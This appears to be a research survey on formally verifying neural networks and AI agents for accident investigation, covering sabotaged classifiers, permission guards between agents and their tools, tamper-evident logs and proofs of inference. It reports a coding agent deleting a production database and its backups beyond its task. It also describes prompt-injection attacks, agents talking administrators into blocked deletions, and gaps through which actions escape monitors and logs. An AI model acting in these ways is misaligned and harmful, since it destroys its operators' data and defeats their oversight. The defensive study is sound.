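| Trigger | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | missed | missed |
| Order 1 | found | found |
| Order 2 | missed | found |
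| Order 3 | missed | missed |

β-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order 2 to luck. They prove that the usual methods of bounding rounding errors can fail if the deployed computer adds the numbers in a different order from the verifier. None of the eight environments they tried activated Order 3, but other orders of addition would. A developer could avoid the problem by fixing the order in the deployed system and making the verifier follow it exactly.

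All these networks were sabotaged, so the results show what an attacker could do, not how often rounding errors invalidate proofs about networks nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested ordinary image classifiers as well. The certifier he examined calculates how far the winning class's score is ahead of each other class's. It certifies an image if every lead is greater than L·ε, where ε is the permitted change to the image and L limits how quickly the lead can shrink as the image changes. For three normally trained networks, Murray's search found false certificates only when ε was around a millionth or less, and none at the values normally used.

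Murray then sabotaged the networks by adding a large constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but causes large rounding errors. The digit classifier still recognised 98.33 per cent of the test images, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000. Murray found that 24 of those certificates were false. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, he found 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of the certified images.

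Murray solves this by separately calculating how far rounding could change the lead for any image within ε, and requiring the lead to be larger by that amount. Suppose the lead is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.3. The old check passes because 0.5 is greater than 0.3. If rounding could change the lead by 0.25, the new check requires a lead of more than 0.55 and rejects the image. The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it takes milliseconds per image. It also rejected few valid certificates except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program applies it, which adds to the trusted base again.

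An investigator who suspects the arithmetic should replay the failing input on the same hardware, with the same libraries and the same number of inputs processed together, and then again at higher precision. If the answers differ, *TAO* (2025) describes how to set a rounding error limit for each operation and narrow the disputed result down to the single operation that exceeded its limit. The replay requires a log of how many inputs were processed together, which few people would think to keep.

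### Pedestrians, drift and retraining

A published standard defines the right rounding constant for libcrux, so someone could have written it down, but no standard defines what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. A rule requiring two legs and an upright body would exclude a wheelchair user, and a woman pushing a bicycle may not look like a typical pedestrian or a typical cyclist. Developers instead collect labelled pictures, which provide examples but no rule for the cases in between.

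Engineers can still specify how much error the rest of the car tolerates. In the braking example, a car at 20 metres per second must start braking 30.6 metres from the obstacle and covers 2 metres between checks. If the network may miss the obstacle in up to five consecutive checks, the car has to start braking at 40.6 metres. The proof can then assume that the network never misses a pedestrian six times in a row, without defining what a pedestrian is.

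After a crash, an investigator can test this assumption by looking at the recorded images or comparing them with another sensor's data. The network's output alone is not enough, because a missed pedestrian and an empty road produce the same entry.

**Drift** is a gradual change away from the conditions the developers assumed. A lens becomes scratched, or electric scooters appear on roads where the developers had photographed only bicycles. For a system with a few numerical inputs, an investigator can calculate the share that fell outside the proved range each month. A rising share would show that the operator had some warning. This check fails if the inputs stay in range but their meaning changes. If a hospital begins to treat patients with weaker kidneys, their ages, weights and temperatures may look the same, but the vancomycin proof assumes a rate of elimination that no longer applies.

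**Retraining** changes the network's weights, and a proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. For example, the small network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 for inputs between 0 and 1. If retraining multiplies the first term by 1.02, the output at x = 0.5 becomes 0.51, which is above the proved limit. Compressing a network to fit on a smaller chip can also break a proved property. If a digital fingerprint shows that the deployed weights differ from the proved ones, an investigator can run the verifier on the deployed weights to find out whether the property still holds. Bhargavan makes a similar point about ordinary code, calling proofs "living artifacts" that developers have to rerun after each change.

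### Are the proofs worthless?

Someone who reads only the list of failures might conclude that "formally verified" is little more than advertising. Symbolic Software uses the phrase "verification theatre", although it also calls formal verification valuable when people apply it honestly. Defenders reply that the faults lay outside what had been proved. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the elimination argument makes it almost true by definition, and a company that had proved only one trivial function could give the same defence.

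The amount of code left outside the proof matters. Bhargavan's earlier library, HACL*, contains 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often reported bugs in about 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. If that pattern holds, an investigator can start with the unproved code, which amounts to little more than one per cent of the code.

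CPython, the standard program for running Python code, gives some idea of how many bugs can remain in software that hasn't been proved correct. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to copy parts of it into Lean. Before trying to prove anything, the agents tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, which is also a good way to detect a model that doesn't match its system. By November they had completed 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports, about one for every ten functions. Most of the bugs were minor, but about 55 could crash the program or corrupt its memory. Testing and experience had evidently not removed them, even though CPython is decades old and very widely used.

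The criticism of libcrux therefore applies more strongly to the claims made for it than to formal verification. Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ in how carefully they document the limits of their proofs and in whether they run those proofs automatically. An investigator with an accurate list of proved modules can examine the rest of the code first. If the list includes modules that the build skipped, the investigator will rule out code that nobody checked.

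## Can anything useful be proved about a language model or an AI agent?

Most AI agents contain few proved modules, because nobody has proved much about the language models inside them. The model is a neural network that produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into tool calls (commands such as "send this email" or "delete this file") and carries them out. A proof can be about the model's weights, the surrounding software, or the effect of the agent's actions on the world. Researchers have had the most success with proofs about the software.

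### Understanding a model to shorten a proof

Language models are transformers, networks in which an operation called attention sets how much each word affects the processing of the others. Verifiers still cannot settle many questions about even small vision transformers, and large language models have billions of parameters.

Running a model on every possible input and counting the right answers proves how accurate it is. But a model that reads just four words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 6 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which is too many to try. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. This task has only 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could try them all, and the average accuracy was 99.92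 per cent.

Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models find the largest number. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that gets the most attention. Each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 62 gets about 12 times as much as 60. They used this knowledge to write 102 kinds of proof, including these four:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved (average) |
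|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also replace parts of the calculation with worst cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2 million | 31.6% |

The proof in the second row relies on the way attention mixes numbers. For the input 5, 62, 9, 30, the proof checks simpler inputs that also end in 30 and have 62 as their largest number, but contain only one other number, either 5 or 9. If the model answers all of these correctly, it must also answer the original correctly. If it fails on any of them, the proof counts the original as a failure, even though the model may answer it correctly. The proved accuracy is therefore lower than the real accuracy.

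The shorter proofs, like interval bounds, can combine worst cases that no single input produces together. A crude version of the third proof established a lower bound of only 34.9 per cent. Gross and colleagues raised this to 70.2 per cent, with about the same amount of computation, by rearranging a sum so that it allowed fewer impossible combinations.

Small errors were harder to deal with. When the researchers approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination. That was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

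A bound on accuracy over all inputs is little help in explaining one wrong answer, but the understanding behind the proof can be more useful to an investigator. In these models, the copying step is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. This matters only when all four numbers in the input are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. If a model gave the wrong answer for 3, 1, 4, 2, an investigator would know to look at the copying step first.

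### From toy models to language models

People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at once. The proof compares the model with this description layer by layer:

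error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

Here K is an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify an error. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error each layer adds. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of one type, but none for the whole model.

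Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. That should make later proofs tighter, but it has not yet produced a useful bound for a complete language model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using compact proofs for a more modest purpose, to grade explanations of a model. A good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

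Researchers often explain a language model through an interpretable stand-in for one of its layers, whose features have labels such as "pathogen". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how far such explanations can be trusted by searching for synonyms that would change the list of the 20 strongest features. Replacing one word reduced the average overlap between the old and new lists to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the stand-in, where 1 means identical lists.

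They then used a neural-network verifier to prove limits on how much a stand-in's output can differ from that of the layer it describes. For an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they proved that each number in the output differs by less than 1. Rephrasing the sentence can change the model's own numbers by about as much. The limits were looser for later layers. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's help cut its limit by about 90 per cent, but they could still prove that a feature would survive rephrasing for only two or three of the 20 features. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the one-word replacements.

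An investigator might find that the feature "delete test data" was active when an agent deleted a real database. That finding describes the stand-in, and a synonym in the instructions might have produced a different label. Ladner and Althoff's method could show how closely the stand-in matches the layer it replaces for similar sentences, but verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model.

### A check between the model and its tools

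On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the founder's account. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, and misused an access token with full rights.

Suppose a similar company puts a small program between its agent and the tools. For each call, the program takes these steps:

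1. Find out which resource the call would change.
2. Refuse the call if it would delete a resource on the protected list, or if step 1 fails. Otherwise allow it.
3. Write the call, the resource and the decision to a log. If this fails, stop.
4. If the decision was to allow the call, run it.

Engineers can prove two theorems about this program. The first is that no sequence of calls deletes a protected database. The proof is by induction over the calls. Every protected database exists at the start, and each call leaves them all in place, because a refused call changes nothing and an allowed call does not delete anything on the list. The second theorem is that the program logs its decision on each call before running it or moving on to the next. This follows from the order of steps 3 and 4.

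The proof covers any call the language model might request, including calls caused by an attacker's instructions, so the engineers don't have to understand the model's weights.

It does assume that the protected list is complete, that step 1 identifies the effect of each call correctly, and that the agent has no other way to reach the database. The last assumption would fail if an agent with a full-rights token sent its command straight to the hosting company. The specification also doesn't rule out an agent emptying every table without deleting the database.

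If the company loses its data anyway, investigators can use the log to narrow down the cause. If the log shows that the program allowed the deletion, the fault is probably in the list or in step 1. If the program allowed a command that emptied the tables, the specification was too narrow. If there is no relevant entry, the command probably took another route, unless someone has altered the log.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states the general conditions under which everything a guard lets through is permitted and accurately recorded. The guard must accept only what the policy permits, and the recorded steps must match what the tools did. *Faramesh* (2026) adds that the same call, policy and system state must always produce the same decision. An investigator can then rerun the check on the logged inputs, which is much harder to do with the model itself.

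Ordinary agent software offers less protection. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three control which tools an agent can see, but none checks the values in each tool call by default. An agent that needs a deletion tool for the staging database could therefore use the same tool on the production database.

### LEANGUARD and Tether

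*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a check of this kind, built in Lean. Its rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the agent has looked up an order before changing it, or that the customer has confirmed the exact change. If information that a rule needs is missing, the check refuses the call. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only when the rules, as formally defined, allow it.

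They tested it on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, with five language models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the agent was told only that its call had been refused, and to 70.9 per cent when it was also told which rule it had broken. The second drop was not statistically significant.

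In a separate test, attackers tried to make the agents misbehave. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents had permission only to read data, so their success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. The result for the telephone company is more encouraging, because its legitimate tasks rarely required changing data. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 per cent.

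Sankar and colleagues also replayed the log of the customer-service test. The replay reproduced all 7,720 of the check's decisions, and Lean proved that each of the 1,613 refusals followed from the rules. In 252 of these refusals, the problem was a value in the call. For 88 of those, a search found a small change and proved that the check would have allowed the changed call. In one case, an agent had requested payment of a telephone bill that was not yet due, and the check would have allowed a request to pay the customer's overdue bill instead. Such a proof answers a counterfactual query about the check, much as soid does for other programs.

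The log can still be wrong about events the proof doesn't cover. In the test, another language model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a change, and it sometimes produced confirmations incorrectly. The check then allowed the call, as it should have on that evidence. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) has the same limitation. Lean has checked the paper's 139 theorems about authorizing agents, but the theorems don't show that the approval service keeps its records correctly.

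LEANGUARD depends on tools with known effects, such as "change order". But a coding agent can run any command, and a one-line command may start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, therefore runs each command in isolation first. It tracks which files the command reads and writes, holds back its network requests, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

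Tether also tracks where information goes. If an agent copies a confidential customer list into a file called "report", Tether marks the report as confidential too. It then blocks the agent from uploading the report to an outside website, which it would have allowed before the copy. Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of their policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network.

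They replayed recorded runs of coding agents and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

These results cover only runs whose actions Tether can track. Between a fifth and a third of the other runs that Sistla and colleagues could replay required a judgment about content, such as whether a change to a program is malicious, which no monitor of this kind can make. They also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it may do less well on new tasks. The seven proofs also assume that Tether correctly translates low-level activity into actions such as "copy" and "upload", which Sistla and colleagues tested but did not prove.

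The same translation also causes some false alarms. If an agent searches every file on the computer for a word, Tether has to treat the agent as having learned whatever the secret files contain, and restricts it from then on. An investigator who sees "agent read secret file" in the log should therefore check whether any of the contents reached the model.

Tether also cannot detect what a command does inside a database, so the company with the production database could only use it to block the agent's access altogether. A check like LEANGUARD could let the agent read the database but not delete it, as long as the agent has no access to a general command line.

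### Changes to the permissions

A proved check enforces whatever policy someone gives it, and people keep changing policies. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows how a small change can go wrong. Suppose an agent may delete test databases A and B once each. The check lists the permission to delete B first, then the permission to delete A. It goes through the list in order and uses up the first permission that fits.

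Someone now widens the first permission to cover either database. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission. It can then delete A again with the second permission, perhaps after a colleague has restored it, but it can no longer delete B. The company wanted to forbid a second deletion of A and allow the deletion of B, so the change has had the opposite effect, although the check has no bug.

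Shivakumar and colleagues developed a method for proving that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls the old one allowed. They tested it on 51 revisions they had written themselves. The method approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. Such a proof does not show that the new policy is safe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves everything the agent could do before, but also allows a second email. An investigator therefore needs the policy in force at the time and its earlier versions.

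People also have to choose the conditions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) attaches a proof to each agent action, based on conditions such as "the user owns the file" and "the file is more than 30 days old". A certificate can prove that a deletion met both conditions, but the file may still have been the only copy of the company's accounts.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. The two overlap, since a permission check is one of the easier parts of an agent to verify.

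### Why did the model try?

Suppose the log shows that the agent asked to delete the production database and the check refused the request. The agent may have confused the production database with the staging copy, followed an instruction hidden in a document, or tried to free disk space. The proof covers every possible request, so it isn't evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

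To choose between possible explanations for a model's deletion request, an investigator needs the text that the model received before making it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a check that bases its decisions partly on such information, including which model call produced a message and which approvals came before an action. If one document contained a hidden instruction, the investigator could run the model 100 times with the document and 100 times without it. If the model requests the deletion in 80 of the runs with the document and in none of the others, the instruction is the likely explanation. This statistical evidence is weaker than a proof, but stronger than the model's own account of its reasons, which may not match what happened inside it.

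A tool check also misses harm that an agent causes through words. If the check refuses an agent's request to delete a database, the agent could tell an administrator that the database is an old copy and ask her to delete it. In Sankar and colleagues' test, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2 per cent of customer-service and travel conversations with the check and 41.0 per cent without it.

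### Proofs about the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

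The vancomycin system is a small example. Its world model describes how the drug's concentration rises and falls, its specification sets the safe limit, and Marabou and Rocq together act as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees for much more capable AI systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea.

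In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious threats. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules for calculating how an AI system's actions will affect people, and engineers often cannot measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For example, engineers could prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens, but to prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need a formal model of what any sequence could do to a human body.

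Supporters reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. This is a weak answer to Dickson's objection. Nobody can calculate a patient's response to a drug from the laws of particle physics. Engineers use approximations they have tested by measurement in particular conditions, and a proof would have to assume that those conditions still hold, as the vancomycin proof does for the patient's kidneys.

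Their better reply is that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify arbitrary ones, and can begin with infrastructure such as cryptographic software and the hardware that runs AI. An untrusted AI system could propose a design together with a proof, and people would need to trust only the checker and the specification. Supporters also expected AI to make proofs much less work to produce. This has started to happen, for example when the ten agents wrote and proved lean-zip.

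Proofs that take less work to produce make this narrower plan more realistic, but they do not supply the missing facts about patients or DNA. Even for software, it is much easier to prove that a program behaves as intended than that it never harms anything else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests to another company's database server and set off a bug that nobody knew about. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every server the program might contact.

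The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifying that an AI system meets its specification among the problems that still need research. A world model could help an investigator even without a complete proof. Developers would have recorded in it what they expected each action to do, and the investigator could compare this with what happened.

### Do impossibility theorems rule this out?

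Some researchers argue that verifying AI systems is mathematically impossible. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) defines the complexity of a piece of data, K(x), as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them.

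Let x be the record of one interaction with an AI system, and let P(x) mean that the system obeyed its policy. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system, there is a limit beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the proof system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then check all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print its x. The program needs only the rules of the proof system and the number n, which takes 20 bits to write down, so it may be a few thousand bits long. But by that statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can print x.

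Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the complex records in which the system obeyed its policy, but this does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns proofs that a record is both compliant and complex, and the difficulty is in proving complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proving complexity is impossible beyond some limit for any data, whether or not it comes from an AI system.

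Proving only that a system complied with a policy can be easy. Suppose a policy requires a car to keep a gap of at least 40.4 metres, and the record contains a million irregular measurements. A program can compare each one with 40.4, however complex the list is, and a record of those comparisons is a proof. The same method works for any policy if a program can decide from a finished record whether it was followed. Hasan recommends certificates for single cases, which is close to what an investigator needs.

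*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) calls a system safe only if it causes no harm on any possible input, and argues that checking this is coNP-complete. One harmful input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such input exists. This is a serious obstacle to certifying large models, but it concerns the hardest cases, and particular systems may be much easier to check. Verifying neural networks with ReLU neurons is also hard in the worst case, yet the best verifiers solved all the ACAS Xu questions in the 2026 competition.

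Yao also argues that safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. Whether this is true depends on the specification and on what counts as part of the system. With the permission check included, for example, every possible set of model weights satisfies "the agent never deletes a protected database", as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

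The argument is more convincing for a broad specification such as "avoid harm". Yao points out that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for complicated behaviour, and for the same reason they cannot write a complete specification or give examples of every case. Proofs about AI agents will therefore have to cover specific actions identified in advance.

An investigator often asks about one run that has already finished. The log can show whether a program requested a deletion at 10:14, even though it may be impossible to establish in general whether the program will ever request one. It is harder to establish what the model would have done in other circumstances. No current method can prove that a large language model would have left the database alone under every possible wording of its instructions. The investigator could only test a sample of rewordings,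 which gives statistical evidence about similar ones.

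## How can an investigator show that the record is true and complete?

A log may show that an agent asked to delete a database at 10:14. Before relying on it, an investigator has to establish which model and software were running, what text the model received, and whether anyone changed the log or left something out. The company that ran the agent usually also kept the log, and may itself be under investigation. The investigator can use cryptography to answer some of these questions without having to trust the company.

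### Fixing the version

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one weight in a model gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A company can use this to fix a version before anything goes wrong:

1. Hash the weights, the software around the model, the settings and the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions.
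2. Sign the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
3. Send the signed list to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and its own signature.
4. After an incident, give the files to the investigator, who hashes them again and compares.

If the hashes match, the investigator has the files that the company registered on that date, but the machine may have loaded different ones. Some chips can hash the software they load and sign the result with a key that the company cannot read. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the investigator must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company.

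Other parts of the system keep changing. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of the retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches for material to add to the prompt. It changes whenever someone adds or removes a document, so the company has to keep dated copies. The full prompt, including the retrieved documents, usually disappears after the request unless the company logs it.

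### Altered entries and missing entries

Suppose an agent's log has five entries:

1. *10:12* The agent starts, using the model whose hash begins 7f3a.
2. *10:13* The agent reads a support ticket.
3. *10:14* The agent asks to delete the customer database.
4. *10:14* The permission check allows the request.
5. *10:15* The server confirms the deletion.

In a hash-chained log, the recorder calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

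h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2), …, h₅ = H(h₄, entry 5)

If someone changes "delete" to "read" in entry 3, then h₃, h₄ and h₅ all change. But anyone who controls the log can recalculate all three, so the recorder has to regularly send its latest hash to someone outside the company. An investigator who obtains the original h₅ from that person can detect a change to any of the five entries.

The chain protects the log's *integrity* (nobody has altered what it contains) but cannot guarantee its *completeness* (nothing is missing). If the recorder never logs the deletion request, it links the permission check directly to the support ticket, and every hash is still correct.

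Sardianos and colleagues therefore designed HANSARD to number events where they happen. In the example, a gateway could number every event before the recorder receives it. If the recorder then left out the request, the log would jump from 2 to 4. A recorder that did its own numbering could leave out the request and number the remaining entries 1 to 4.

| What happened | Does an outside copy of h₅ expose it? | Do the gateway's numbers expose it? |
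|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrote entry 3 later | yes | no |
| Someone removed entry 3 later | yes | yes |
| Someone cut off entries 4 and 5 later | yes | no |
| The recorder never wrote entry 3 | no | yes |
| The agent bypassed the gateway | no | no |

An outside copy of a hash protects only the entries up to that hash. If the last hash to leave the company was h₃, someone could delete entries 4 and 5 without leaving a trace. A company that sends out its latest hash once an hour can therefore hide up to an hour of activity.

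If the agent bypassed the gateway, the investigator needs a record from somewhere else. The hosting company that stored the database may have its own log of the commands it received, which could show a deletion command that never passed through the gateway. Agreement between the two logs is stronger evidence when separate organisations keep them, because a forger would have to change records at both.

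### A recorder for agents

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents as it stood in October 2026. The recorder intercepts an agent's calls to models and tools, so it records what the program sent rather than what the agent reported. At the end of a run, it puts the prompts, responses and tool calls into a folder called a run capsule, with a hash of each evidence file. Sealing the capsule adds a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a log of all sealed capsules. Checking that log takes about two seconds per million entries.

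The documentation is unusually open about the system's limits:

- **Sealing is optional.** Nothing checks the hashes in an unsealed capsule.
- **Recording can fail while the agent continues.** If NovaFabric has an error or cannot keep up, it drops events and notes the loss in the capsule. An investigator can then see that the record is incomplete but cannot recover what is missing. The permission check described earlier, which stops when it cannot write to its log, avoids this problem, but a full disk would bring the whole service to a halt.
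- **An intact capsule is not necessarily trustworthy.** A signature shows only that someone had the key, and anyone can set up a timestamping service and choose the time. NovaFabric's verifier reports such cases separately.
- **The agent can write to its own capsule.** An agent could plant links there to files elsewhere on the computer. NovaFabric now removes most kinds of link and records the attempt, but it does not treat one kind, hard links, as tampering.
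- **Capsules contain sensitive data.** NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses at every setting, and its scanner for secrets misses passwords, among other things.

Versions before 0.107 could also accept a forged timestamp, so an investigator should recheck older capsules with a current version. An evaluation of an earlier release exists, but nobody has repeated it since the engine changed.

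NovaFabric can replay the agent's program with the recorded model responses. If the program makes a call for which the capsule has no recorded response, the replay stops and reports the difference. This tests the software around the model, so if that software turned a harmless response into a deletion command, the replay should reproduce the mistake. An experimental mode also lets the investigator substitute a different model response and see what the program would have done. Neither mode shows whether the model would give the same response again.

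### Proving what a hidden model did

Many companies rent a model from a provider that keeps the weights secret, so an investigator may have no weights to hash. Kroll, Huey and colleagues address a similar problem in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), where they argue that publishing a decision-making program's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its owner accountable. The owner can use two cryptographic tools to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret.

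A **commitment** works like a sealed envelope. The owner chooses a long random number r and publishes c = H(W, r), where W is the model's weights. Nobody can work out W from c, and the owner cannot later find different weights that fit c.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is:

*I know W and r such that H(W, r) = c, and the model with weights W, given prompt x, produces output y.*

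If a bank used a model to refuse someone a loan, such a proof would show that the committed model produced the refusal. The customer could also check that the bank had published the same c to everyone. The proof would not show that the model was fair or that the refusal was correct.

Checking such a proof can take far less work than running the model. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the owner claims that C = A × B, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Recomputing C the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes about 50 million. A wrong C is very unlikely to pass if the numbers in v come from a large enough range. Proof systems for language models use more complex tests based on the same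 principle, and zero-knowledge systems also mask the numbers that the checker sees.

Producing the proof is much more expensive. *DiFR* (2025) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) list the costs of earlier systems. In November 2026 there were two large advances. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, introduced a system that does not hide the weights. Times in the table refer to tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes:

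| System | Model | Parameters | Work proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | one pass through the model | 803 s |
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 | 7 billion | one token | 2,646 s |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3 | 8 billion | one token | 150 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s |

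FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together, and Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each proof takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, and that proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

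An investigator has to know what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Solberg, who developed the competing system, Sable, adds that FlashProve does not check random choices between tokens, and that a reply someone has cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. But Sable would leak a company's secret weights after about 20,000 proofs.

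FlashProve's own trusted base may also contain errors. Its developers proved the protocol secure in Lean, but according to Pogorelec, they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Both systems prove statements about a copy of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In a test on encyclopedia text, Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A company therefore has to serve the copy from the start, because if it serves the original and tries to prove a reply afterwards, the copy may well produce a different reply. Cost is a smaller obstacle for an investigator checking a few replies, since a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents.

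Song leaves the provider's normal model in place and proves randomly chosen parts of its calculation. By default, the method is designed to catch a provider if the wrong parts make up at least half of the computing work. Each sample then has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing the fraud, so the chance that all 105 samples miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider made 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of escaping detection once would be about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

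This would catch a provider that secretly used a cheaper model for the whole reply. The same threshold applies to the words of the reply, so a provider could change one word, such as "keep" to "delete", and still pass. Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee, but they may be what an investigator is looking for. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by 6.6 and still lets a single changed word through in a long reply.

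A faster approach is to commit to all the intermediate values and reveal a few of them when someone asks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof about a model with 7 billion parameters. However, each check reveals some of the weights.

### Running the model again

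An investigator who has the right model and the full prompt may still get a different answer, for several reasons:

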